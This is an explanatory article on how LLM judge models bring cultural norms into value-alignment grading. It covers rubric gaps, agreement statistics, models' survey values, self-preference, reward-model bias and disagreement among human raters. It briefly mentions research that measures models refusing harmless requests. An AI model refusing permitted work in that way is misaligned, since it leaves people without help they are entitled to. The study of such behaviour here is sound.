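# The Cultural Vantage Point of Judge Models in Value Alignment Evaluations

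## How a language model grades responses for cultural fit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions for people in nearly every country. Value alignment is the effort to make their answers fit what people value. Values differ from place to place, so researchers need a way to check whether an answer suits the person who asked. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model, the judge, to score, label or rank the first model's responses. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues gave this practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in 2023.

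The use of language models as judges spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-research conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers checked a judge against human judgments. Adoption in medicine started later and grew faster. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

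Grading instructions rarely cover everything, so a judge model has to apply other norms where they leave gaps. Those norms are its cultural vantage point. The term describes a pattern in the model's scores and does not imply that the model has beliefs or belongs to a culture.

### One grading run

Suppose a 27-year-old woman asks two language models, "My parents are against my marrying the person I love. What should I do?" Model X advises her to tell her parents kindly that the decision is hers, and to set a wedding date. Model Y advises her to ask an aunt her parents trust to speak to them, and to leave the date open until they have talked.

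The researcher sends the judge each response, along with the question and a rubric (the written scoring instruction). The rubric here is "Rate from 1 to 5 how respectful the response is of the user's cultural background." The judge returns a number, sometimes with a short reason. The researcher repeats this for a few hundred questions and publishes each model's average score.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had five judge models score 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, written for five African communities. They ran each judge three times and averaged the scores, because a judge's output varies from run to run. Nineteen members of the communities scored the stories on the same scale, from 0 (no recognizable cultural markers) to 100, with a description for each band of scores. Even with these descriptions, a grader has to decide what counts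 as "meaningful integration" of a cultural marker.

In the marriage case, two graders can both follow the rubric and still disagree about what "respectful" means. One interprets it as treating the woman as someone entitled to decide, and gives X a 5 and Y a 3. The other interprets it as honoring the parents' place in the family, and gives X a 2 and Y a 5. Suppose that 40 of 200 questions involve a conflict like this one, with the same scores each time, and that both graders give both models a 4 on the other 160. X then averages 4.2 and Y 3.8 under the first grader, while X averages 3.6 and Y 4.2 under the second, so the two graders rank the models in opposite order.

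People can also disagree when they judge cultural framing. In *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of the questions used to test language models, two people coded 52 questions with the same rubric. They agreed less often than chance would predict on whether a question had an "individualist framing".

Splitting the rubric's vague word into two criteria, respect for the woman's choice and respect for her parents, doesn't determine a winner unless the rubric also gives their weights. X earns credit for the first and Y for the second. If the first criterion has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, X leads by 2*w* − 1, so it wins when *w* is above one half and loses when *w* is below. If the rubric gives no value for *w*, a judge that picks a winner has supplied the weight itself.

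Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this "silent value completion" and measured how often it happens. On 400 pairs of responses where the criteria conflicted and the rubric gave no way to trade them off, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, failed to state the premise behind its verdict 29.8% of the time. They also gave six smaller models the exact criterion scores and an explicit rule to declare no winner when criteria conflicted. With reasoning switched off, the six models still named winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Every choice that stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped went to the response that won more criteria, a rule the instructions had forbidden.

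Reasoning nearly eliminated the rule-breaking (2 violations in 9,720 judgments), but it cannot recover a weight that nobody specified. The test items were sums and unit conversions, so the results show that judges fill gaps, but not which culture's norms they use to fill them.

The published average, such as 3.6 for Model X, also doesn't show which sense of "respectful" the judge model used. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem when a manager asks a model for the "most qualified" candidate and gets back one name, as if "qualified" had only one meaning.

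### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "cultural evaluation" to refer to three tasks, and how much a judge model's own norms matter depends a good deal on the task.

The most constrained kind of grading checks a response against a documented norm. The judge receives a written statement of what people in some country expect and decides whether the response fits it. For the marriage question, the statement might be "Adult children consult their parents before agreeing to marry", which Y fits and X probably does not. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind for 75 countries, built from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference on customs. In one item, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented norm is that people there do not open gifts when they receive them. The judge sees the country, the norm, the situation,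 the question and the response, and labels the response aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Human annotators with the same information agreed with one of the two judges on 85.7% of 105 labels.

This leaves the judge little discretion, though the norm may be outdated or may hold for only part of a country. For *VideoNorms* (2025), experts checked 100 American and 100 Chinese gradings in which GPT-5 compared a model's output with a reference, and found fault with 5 of the American gradings and 6 of the Chinese ones. The paper argues that such an easy comparison should not produce cultural bias, which is plausible for close paraphrases but less so when a good answer departs from the reference. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which uses riddles from many communities, reports that individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

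A judge model has to supply far more itself when it predicts whether people in a country would accept a response, because it is given the country's name but no norm to apply. The prediction depends on what the model has learned about people's expectations there and how they weigh one expectation against another. Where that knowledge is missing, the model falls back on its defaults. The prediction can still be right or wrong, and researchers can check it by asking people in the country.

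In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) showed 31 short texts and dialogues to 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, and asked whether the AI in each one displayed a fault such as stereotyping or reinforcing a delusion. Of the 11 questions behind the material, only one drew the same majority answer in all 12 countries. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose for their main experiment, matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. With only five people per country, some of the mismatches may be due to the small samples rather than the judge.

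A judge can also be asked to describe the values a response expresses, without approving or disapproving of them. In *LLM-GLOBE*, which *JuICE* (2026) lists among existing cultural benchmarks, several models score responses along the value dimensions of GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership. A judge might report that X's advice expresses independence and Y's expresses family loyalty. The judge's own norms still affect these descriptions because they set the baseline. It could classify "Speak kindly to your parents" as filial duty or plain good manners, depending on how much deference it treats as ordinary. To grade cultural fit, someone must also decide which values suit which country.

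The rubric in the marriage example does not specify which of these three jobs the judge should do, so the judge must also decide which one "respectful of the user's cultural background" calls for.

### Five places where norms can enter

Cultural norms can influence a published result through the judge's training, the rubric, the prompt's language and scored examples, and the human grades researchers use to validate the judge.

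Training may lead a judge model to favor some countries' norms before it receives any instructions. When Arif and colleagues asked three models for advice without naming a country, the answers fit the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. The models were giving advice rather than grading it, but judges are the same kind of model.

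The rubric affects grades through its undefined words, as described above, and through the criteria its author thought to include. A rubric with a line for "supports the user's autonomy" but none for family harmony favors X before the judge reads any responses.

Language can change a score even when the content of the response stays the same. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, warns that verdicts vary with the language of the prompt and that judges often overrate performance in languages with little training text. Of 650 papers that mention LLM judges, the survey found only 33 that used them on multilingual or low-resource material.

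Many prompts also include a few scored responses to show the judge what a 2 or a 5 looks like. If every 5 goes to advice like X's, the examples implicitly define "respectful" as that kind of advice. Ochieng and colleagues deliberately left out community-specific examples to test how judges perform with a general rubric alone.

The human grades determine which judge a researcher trusts, though they are easy to overlook because they need not appear in the prompt. If all the raters read "respectful" as the first grader did, a judge that applies the same reading passes and one that applies the other reading fails. Researchers usually reduce several raters' grades to one "gold label" per response. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that this affects which judge they select when a criterion allows more than one correct rating. The choice of raters can matter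 as much. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that six judges' scores for the same images were closer, on average, to Chinese raters' scores than to American raters' scores.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its grades with those of human raters on the same responses. They report the result in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

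Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which judge and rater give the same grade. It flatters graders who mostly say yes. Suppose a judge and a rater each accept or reject 200 responses:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of 200, or 85%. But each accepts 80% of the responses, so two graders who accepted at that rate at random would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance alone yields agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the graders actually cover:

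kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that accepted all 200 responses would agree with this rater 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The table also shows that the judge's 85% agreement is weakest on the responses the rater rejected. The judge accepted 15 of those 40, and they are usually the ones a cultural evaluation needs to catch.

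The gap between percent agreement and kappa also appears in real data. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), people coded research papers. They agreed 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 69% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but kappa was nearly the same (0.51 and 0.52) because guesses coincide less often when there are more options. Arif and colleagues' 85.7% agreement came with a kappa of 0.72, well above the 0.53 in the example at almost the same percentage.

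When grades have an order, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Under the common quadratic weighting, a one-point disagreement on a 1-to-5 scale is penalized a sixteenth as much as a four-point disagreement. The judge that matched local majorities 67.7% of the time in Ayad and colleagues' study had a weighted kappa of 0.631.

For numerical scores, researchers usually report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't measure whether one set is higher than the other. If raters give five responses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 out of 100, and the judge gives them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is 1 even though every judge score is 40 points too high. With a pass mark of 50, the raters pass one response and the judge passes all five. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's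 scores and the raters', does reflect this gap and is 40 in this example.

Judge models and community members both scored the stories that Ochieng and colleagues generated for the Xichangana community in Mozambique. The judges' scores correlated moderately with the community members' scores, at 0.39 to 0.51, but were 35 to 45 points higher. The community's average was 24.5, which the rubric describes as weak or generic use of cultural markers. The judges' scores were in the 60s, most of which falls in the band for stories "broadly aligned" with the community.

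A correlation reported by itself should therefore be read with some care. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o and native annotators when the judge is given a human reference answer. *CURE* (2025) reports 0.72 to 0.81 for a judge using a cultural rubric. Both figures are good evidence that the judges rank responses in roughly the right order, but they don't rule out scores that are consistently too high. In the *CURE* audit, about a third of the 78 worst disagreements involved conflicts between norms where the grading missed an unstated cultural priority, much as in the marriage case.

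### Where the scores go

Judge scores appear in leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, and developers and buyers consult these when choosing a model. In the invented example, the choice between X and Y depends on which sense of "respectful" the judge applied.

Scores also serve as training signals. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model in training writes eight responses to the same question, and a judge scores each one against a rubric. The training algorithm then uses the differences in score to make the better-scoring responses more likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

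Only differences within the group count, so a judge that scores everything 40 points too high does little damage here, although it would ruin a leaderboard with a pass mark. A judge that favors X's kind of advice is more worrying because it will push the model the same way on every question about family and marriage, even though its average score may look reasonable.

There is some direct evidence that a judge's preferences carry over to models trained on its scores. For *QUBRIC* (2026), researchers changed only the judge in the training setup. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and more of the trained model's outputs then hit the length limit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cautions that models trained on judge scores inherit the judges' biases, and that combining several judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural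 bias would be passed on in the same way. They measured judges but did not train a model on the scores, so the argument about culture still relies on the analogy with length.

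## The values a judge model starts with

Researchers usually look for a model's default values by giving it a survey written for people and comparing its answers with theirs. Esin Durmus and colleagues did this in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the questions come from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of values. Models in these early studies answered most like people in Western countries. Telling a model to answer as a citizen of a named country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), but the Western default remained.

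Nearly all of those models came from American companies. Their lean could have come from the developer's country, or from English training text and fine-tuning methods that developers everywhere use. If the developer's country were the cause, a researcher could get a different cultural vantage point just by choosing a judge developed in another country.

### Chinese and American models on the same surveys

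*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two surveys to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese companies. The American group included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Chinese group included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. All of these have successors, though some 2026 studies still use models of this generation as judges.

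One survey was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, in which people rate how well each of 36 statements describes them. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. They also used 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants. Each model answered every item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese under each of three instructions, which specified a Chinese persona, an American persona or no nationality.

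To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues first standardized each respondent's answers by subtracting that respondent's average and dividing by the spread. Ratings of 8, 5 and 2 for three acts then give the same profile as ratings of 6, 5 and 4. The researchers measured the similarity of two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. For standardized answers, the cosine equals the correlation, so it is also unaffected by whether a model's ratings are higher overall than the participants'.

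They then fitted a regression to the similarity of every participant to every model:

similarity = a + b × nationality + c × origin + d × nationality × origin

Nationality is the participant's country, and origin is the country of the model's developer. Both are coded as 0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. The coefficient b for nationality therefore measures how much more similar a model is, on average, to Chinese participants than to American participants. On the World Values Survey it was −.30, so the models were much closer to the Americans.

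The interaction term, d, measures how much that gap depends on who built the model. It was .03, so the gap is −.30 + (.03 × 0.5) = −.285 for Chinese models and −.30 − (.03 × 0.5) = −.315 for American models. Choosing a Chinese developer over an American one therefore narrows the gap by about a tenth. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap was smaller, about .175, and the interaction was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' Chinese answers and American participants with the English ones, so the gap cannot come from questioning the models only in English.

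A further regression asked what happens when the survey language, the persona or the developer's country matches the participant's nationality. The coefficients show the change in similarity:

| What matches the participant's nationality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Survey language | +.017 | +.042 |
| Persona | +.014 | +.038 |
| Developer origin | +.004 | +.008 |
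| Language × persona | +.003 (not significant) | +.006 |
| Language × origin | +.016 | +.011 |
| Persona × origin | +.013 | −.014 |
| Language × persona × origin | +.008 (not significant) | +.031 |

Language and persona both have larger effects than developer origin, but all three effects are small beside a gap of .30. On the World Values Survey, a matching persona adds .031 when the developer comes from the participant's country and .045 when it does not. A Chinese persona therefore moved American models toward Chinese participants slightly more than it moved Chinese models. The three-way interaction shows that this difference depends on language, because the persona-by-origin interaction is close to zero when the survey language matches and about −.03 when it doesn't. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the persona-by-origin interaction has the opposite sign, so personas worked better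 on models from the same country. With effects this small and inconsistent, a researcher could hardly predict how a persona will affect a particular judge.

The significance levels also deserve some caution because the regression counts each participant-model pair as an observation, which produces many observations from only ten models per country. Five models also refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison on that survey excludes them.

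Haslett and colleagues then removed items to see which ones produced the gap. Dropping the care items narrowed the gap on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire by .056, about a third of the total. On the World Values Survey, the items that contributed most were homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without entitlement. Models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and claiming those benefits less justifiable. A judge with these defaults might lean noticeably when it grades advice about sex or discipline, but nothing in the survey results suggests the same lean on gifts or greetings.

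The World Values Survey result is stronger than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire result, because the questionnaire does not separate American and Chinese participants well. The average Chinese answer on it was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. All 20 models still leaned further toward the American answers than the Chinese average did.

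### Beyond two countries

A model's values can be closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people without being close to those of Americans. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" give answers that place them among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of cultural values. Their answers also vary much less than those of real populations. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), several of the seven models matched public opinion well in only a few countries, such as the United States and Canada, and poorly in most.

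*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examines advice rather than survey answers. It compares 840 responses to personal dilemmas, collected from three models in ten countries, with World Values Survey data. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the local population, with the largest gap in Nigeria. In Japan it was less individualist, apparently because the models reproduced a traditional stereotype of the country. The individualist lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work. A single label such as "Western" hides most of this variation. The study also used scores from a judge model, so its results depend on how that model rates individualism.

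Models' survey answers are also unstable. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a question or its answer options changes how models reply. It also points out that earlier comparisons ignored how people's answers to different questions correlate.

### From survey answers to grades

No published study appears to have measured where a set of judge models fall on values surveys and then tested whether those positions predict the models' cultural grading errors. The evidence for a link is indirect, and some related evidence counts against it.

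In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about language model behaviors such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and their answers grouped into five stable traits. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of those responses on the same traits, and three judge models rated all 2,500.

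The people and the judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between .55 and .78, so noise in them does not explain the low correlation. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. The models' self-descriptions showed some correspondence with the human ratings only for wordiness (.40), and even there the confidence interval included zero.

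On one trait, responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 and with human ratings at .18. That difference comes from a single uncorrected test (p = .04), but it is a reason not to validate a judge against other models' self-reports. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses such self-reports for part of its validation of GPT-4o as a judge of values. It also compares the judge with three human annotators on 150 responses and finds correlations of about .74, which is much better support for the judge.

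The ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include tradition, security and self-direction, are closer to cultural values than Contreras's traits are. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese models filled in a standard questionnaire on these values. They then faced dilemmas adapted from 3,000 Reddit posts and chose among four courses of action, each expressing a different value. The correlation between the values a model endorsed and the values it chose averaged .32, compared with .41 for 47 American participants, so people are not much more consistent. Both figures are rough because each correlation compares only ten values.

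Developer origin had almost no effect when the models chose the best of several actions, a task much like judging. The ten models' choice profiles correlated at .99 or higher. That fits the small effect of developer origin in Lee and colleagues' image ratings, and it suggests that a jury of American and Chinese models may be less varied than it looks. But the profiles record only how often a model picked each value, so two models could choose tradition equally often but in different dilemmas. The evidence is also limited to English posts from an American website.

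Some studies compare models' stated positions directly with their verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' scores on the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their decisions in moral dilemmas. It found few associations, and these differed between languages. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their differing political leanings, from Grok-4.1 on the right to GPT-4.1-mini on the left. The judges still agreed closely, with kappas of .84 to .91. They also scored a balanced response as leaning left and strongly penalized a right-leaning one. The differences between the judges' own positions evidently mattered less than a shared lean.

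A model can also look neutral in a survey and take sides as a judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including 100 norms from different countries, such as whether it is proper to give gifts with both hands. Five models first answered the questions, with "debatable" as an option. Another copy of each model then wrote an argument for each side, and the model judged the pair, with ties allowed. In every dataset, the models called ties less often than they had answered neutrally. When they scored each argument separately, the results for cultural norms varied by model.

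Radharapu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a hidden stance. That is plausible, but they also found that judges gave considerable weight to how well an argument was written, so a judge may pick the better-written essay without favoring its conclusion. The experiment does show that a judge that answers a survey neutrally may still not grade neutrally.

### Self-preference as a possible route

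Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text like its own. It could let the judge's default values affect grades even if the judge never weighs those values explicitly. A judge that would have told the woman in the marriage example to set a wedding date may grade Model X's advice higher because it resembles the judge's own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

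self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own model

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is 1.2 positions. Because every judge ranks the same text, writing better answers does not raise a model's score on this measure. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. A rubric did not remove the effect. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

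Other studies find much less self-preference. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but judges from OpenAI and Google gave nearly the same difference, which left a bias of 0.01. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded their own work more harshly while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 graded theirs more leniently, partly because some judges grade all models more strictly. The format may explain part of the disagreement. Ansari and colleagues allowed no ties, so a slight preference among eight similar answers can move one of them several places in the ranking.

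Self-preference would carry values into a grade if it reflected a shared idea of what good advice contains, but not if it reflected a taste for familiar wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed wording from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a common pool. Each model's selections remained recognizable, yet self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made them. This weakens the case that self-preference carries values, though story constraints are very different from family advice. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds that a judge's preference for long answers can look like self-preference if the judge also writes long answers.

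These measurements can also miss a cultural lean that all the judges share. Suppose all eight judges favor advice that puts the individual first. The seven outside judges then rank such an answer as high as the model that wrote it does, and the formula gives a self-preference score of zero. Huang and colleagues found almost identical value profiles across ten models, so this is a realistic possibility. Detecting a shared lean requires human raters.

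### Cultural lean in reward models

Reward models are language models trained to score responses, usually on examples of which response people preferred. Because these scores are grades, researchers can check them directly for a lean toward certain values, without using a questionnaire.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) provides the most direct test of a national lean. The researchers took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling 7B reward model score the same answer with each of 181 country names filled in. The model's ranking of countries correlated at .926 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans and at .849 with the 2023 poll. The researchers did not compare the ranking with polls from other countries, where people might rank many of the same places similarly. The test also measures the model's attitudes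 toward countries, not whether it applies a particular country's norms.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with 60 groups in the United States. The models ranked the groups fairly consistently (average correlation .67) and came closest to people from the South with less formal education. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not correct the pattern. These results are hard to reconcile with the liberal answers Haslett and colleagues got from chat models, and are a reason not to assume every kind of judge has the same defaults.

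Some of the difference comes from the language model that a reward model starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 prompts, Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, a medium-sized effect.

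The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilized. The Llama and Gemma versions came close together only after roughly 100,000 human preferences, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Llama and Gemma both come from American developers, so developer origin could not have predicted the difference between them, which resembles the one between X's and Y's advice. However, one-word answers are weak evidence of how a judge would grade a paragraph, and the researchers did not compare the scores with any country's values.

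*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tests how accurately reward models judge responses across ten cultures. The models had to pick the one suitable response out of four, and values proved the hardest of the four subject areas. When the researchers altered the responses, the better models' scores changed most with the cultural content, while the weaker models' scores changed more when the culture's name was removed, the text was rephrased or its language was switched. A low score from a weaker model may therefore reflect a missing culture name rather than a cultural judgment. Training data can help. In *CRISP* (2026), small reward models trained on culture-specific preferences chose suitable responses more reliably than much larger general ones.

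The evidence is mixed on whether these tendencies carry over to the models that reward models help train. The 2025 benchmark study used 17 reward models to train the same language model. The reward models that did better on the study's cultural test produced models that did better on other cultural tasks. But the chat model trained with Starling's reward scores did not adopt Starling's ranking of countries. The researchers suggest that questions involving this ranking may never have come up during training, in which case the reward model had no opportunity to pass on its preferences.

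## Whose judgments count as the standard

Only human raters can reveal a bias that every judge model shares, but raters have norms of their own. When a judge model is said to "agree with humans," its scores match those of the particular people a researcher hired. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) had five PhD-level raters at American universities score how appropriate various actions were, and used their average as the standard for every model. It acknowledges that people elsewhere may have different standards.

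How much this matters depends on how much people disagree across countries compared with within them.

### Disagreement between and within countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. They were highest in the Arab countries (1.19 on a five-point scale) and lowest in Oceania and the region around China (both 0.80).

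These differences are real but small. Region accounted for 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5%. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018).

Moral values explain some of the individual differences. Raters who scored one point above their national average on care, the concern to avoid harming others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The coefficient for the national average was larger (0.27) but not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 21 countries to compare. The result is evidence that individual values matter, and national values may matter too. Half the raters received a written definition of "extremely offensive", which reduced the regional differences but did not remove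 them. A more precise rubric may have the same limited effect.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratings to compare agreement within and between regions, and found little difference. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between them. Half of the comments were chosen because they were likely to cause disagreement, so agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher. The regions also didn't split simply into the West and everyone else. Most raters in North America and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not.

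One useful check is how much two groups of raters would disagree if nationality played no role. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, using CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts. Five raters in each of five countries (Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) labeled every post as hate speech or not, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts, and the labels for pairs of countries matched on 78.8% on average.

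The researchers then ignored nationality, repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 raters, and compared the groups' majority labels. These agreed 81% of the time, compared with about 79% for national groups, so nationality added roughly two percentage points to disagreement that would mostly have existed anyway. Some pairs of countries differed much more than others. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than the random groups did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Singapore differed most from the other countries, but its raters also came from a recruitment platform that no other country used, which may explain part of the gap.

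Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the advice in the marriage example than offensive posts are. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they had 15,000 people, from nationally representative samples in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, choose among chatbot responses to everyday requests. The responses expressed different values, such as by offering religious or secular consolation to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within all five countries, with a substantial share of people on each side of both value dimensions the study measured. An Indian reference pool for the marriage question could easily include people who prefer Model X's advice to Model Y's.

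There is also good evidence that values differ between countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from, based on their answers to a long values survey. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The two findings are compatible because small differences accumulate. Suppose the average answers in two countries differ by 0.4 standard deviations on every question. A guess at a person's country based on one answer is then right 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With 40 independent questions, the gap between the countries grows by a factor of √40, to about 2.5 standard deviations, and the guess is right about 90% of the time. Real survey answers are correlated, so accuracy improves more slowly in practice. Similarly, one grade is weak evidence of a rater's country, but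 a small national difference can still change a model's average over hundreds of graded responses.

Agreement among raters within a country also depends on the task. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers per country rated how culturally sensitive each test item was, and their weighted kappa averaged 0.50. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), local raters judged whether responses were safe and whether they were culturally appropriate, and reliability was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore. A judge model's agreement with raters is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agree with each other.

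### The agreement ceiling

If raters disagree, even a perfect judge cannot match their average exactly. The limit follows from a simple model in which each rater's score for a response is the pool's shared view plus a personal deviation:

score = shared view + deviation

Let S be the variance of the shared view across responses and D the variance of the deviations. Two raters have only the shared view in common, so the expected correlation between them, called the single-rater reliability, is

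r = S / (S + D)

Averaging n raters leaves S unchanged and divides D by n, as long as the deviations are independent. The reliability of the average is then

R = S / (S + D/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how reliability changes with the number of raters. If one rater's reliability is 0.33, the combined reliability of five raters is (5 × 0.33) / (1 + 4 × 0.33) = 0.71.

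Now take a judge whose scores equal the shared view exactly. Its covariance with the raters' average is S, and the two standard deviations are √S and √(S + D/n), so the correlation is

S / (√S × √(S + D/n)) = √R = √0.71 = 0.84

No judge can be expected to correlate above about 0.84 with the average of these five raters, so a judge that reaches 0.70 has achieved 83% of the maximum. That maximum would be 0.57 with a single rater and 0.95 with twenty.

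The ceiling differs from human performance. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of second-language speakers. The average of so many raters is very reliable, so the ceiling was 0.99, but the paper's benchmark for a single trained rater was about 0.6. A model that scored 0.70 would be far below the ceiling but above the single-rater benchmark.

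A judge's inconsistency lowers the maximum correlation further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.8, the maximum correlation in the example falls from 0.84 to √(0.71 × 0.8) = 0.75.

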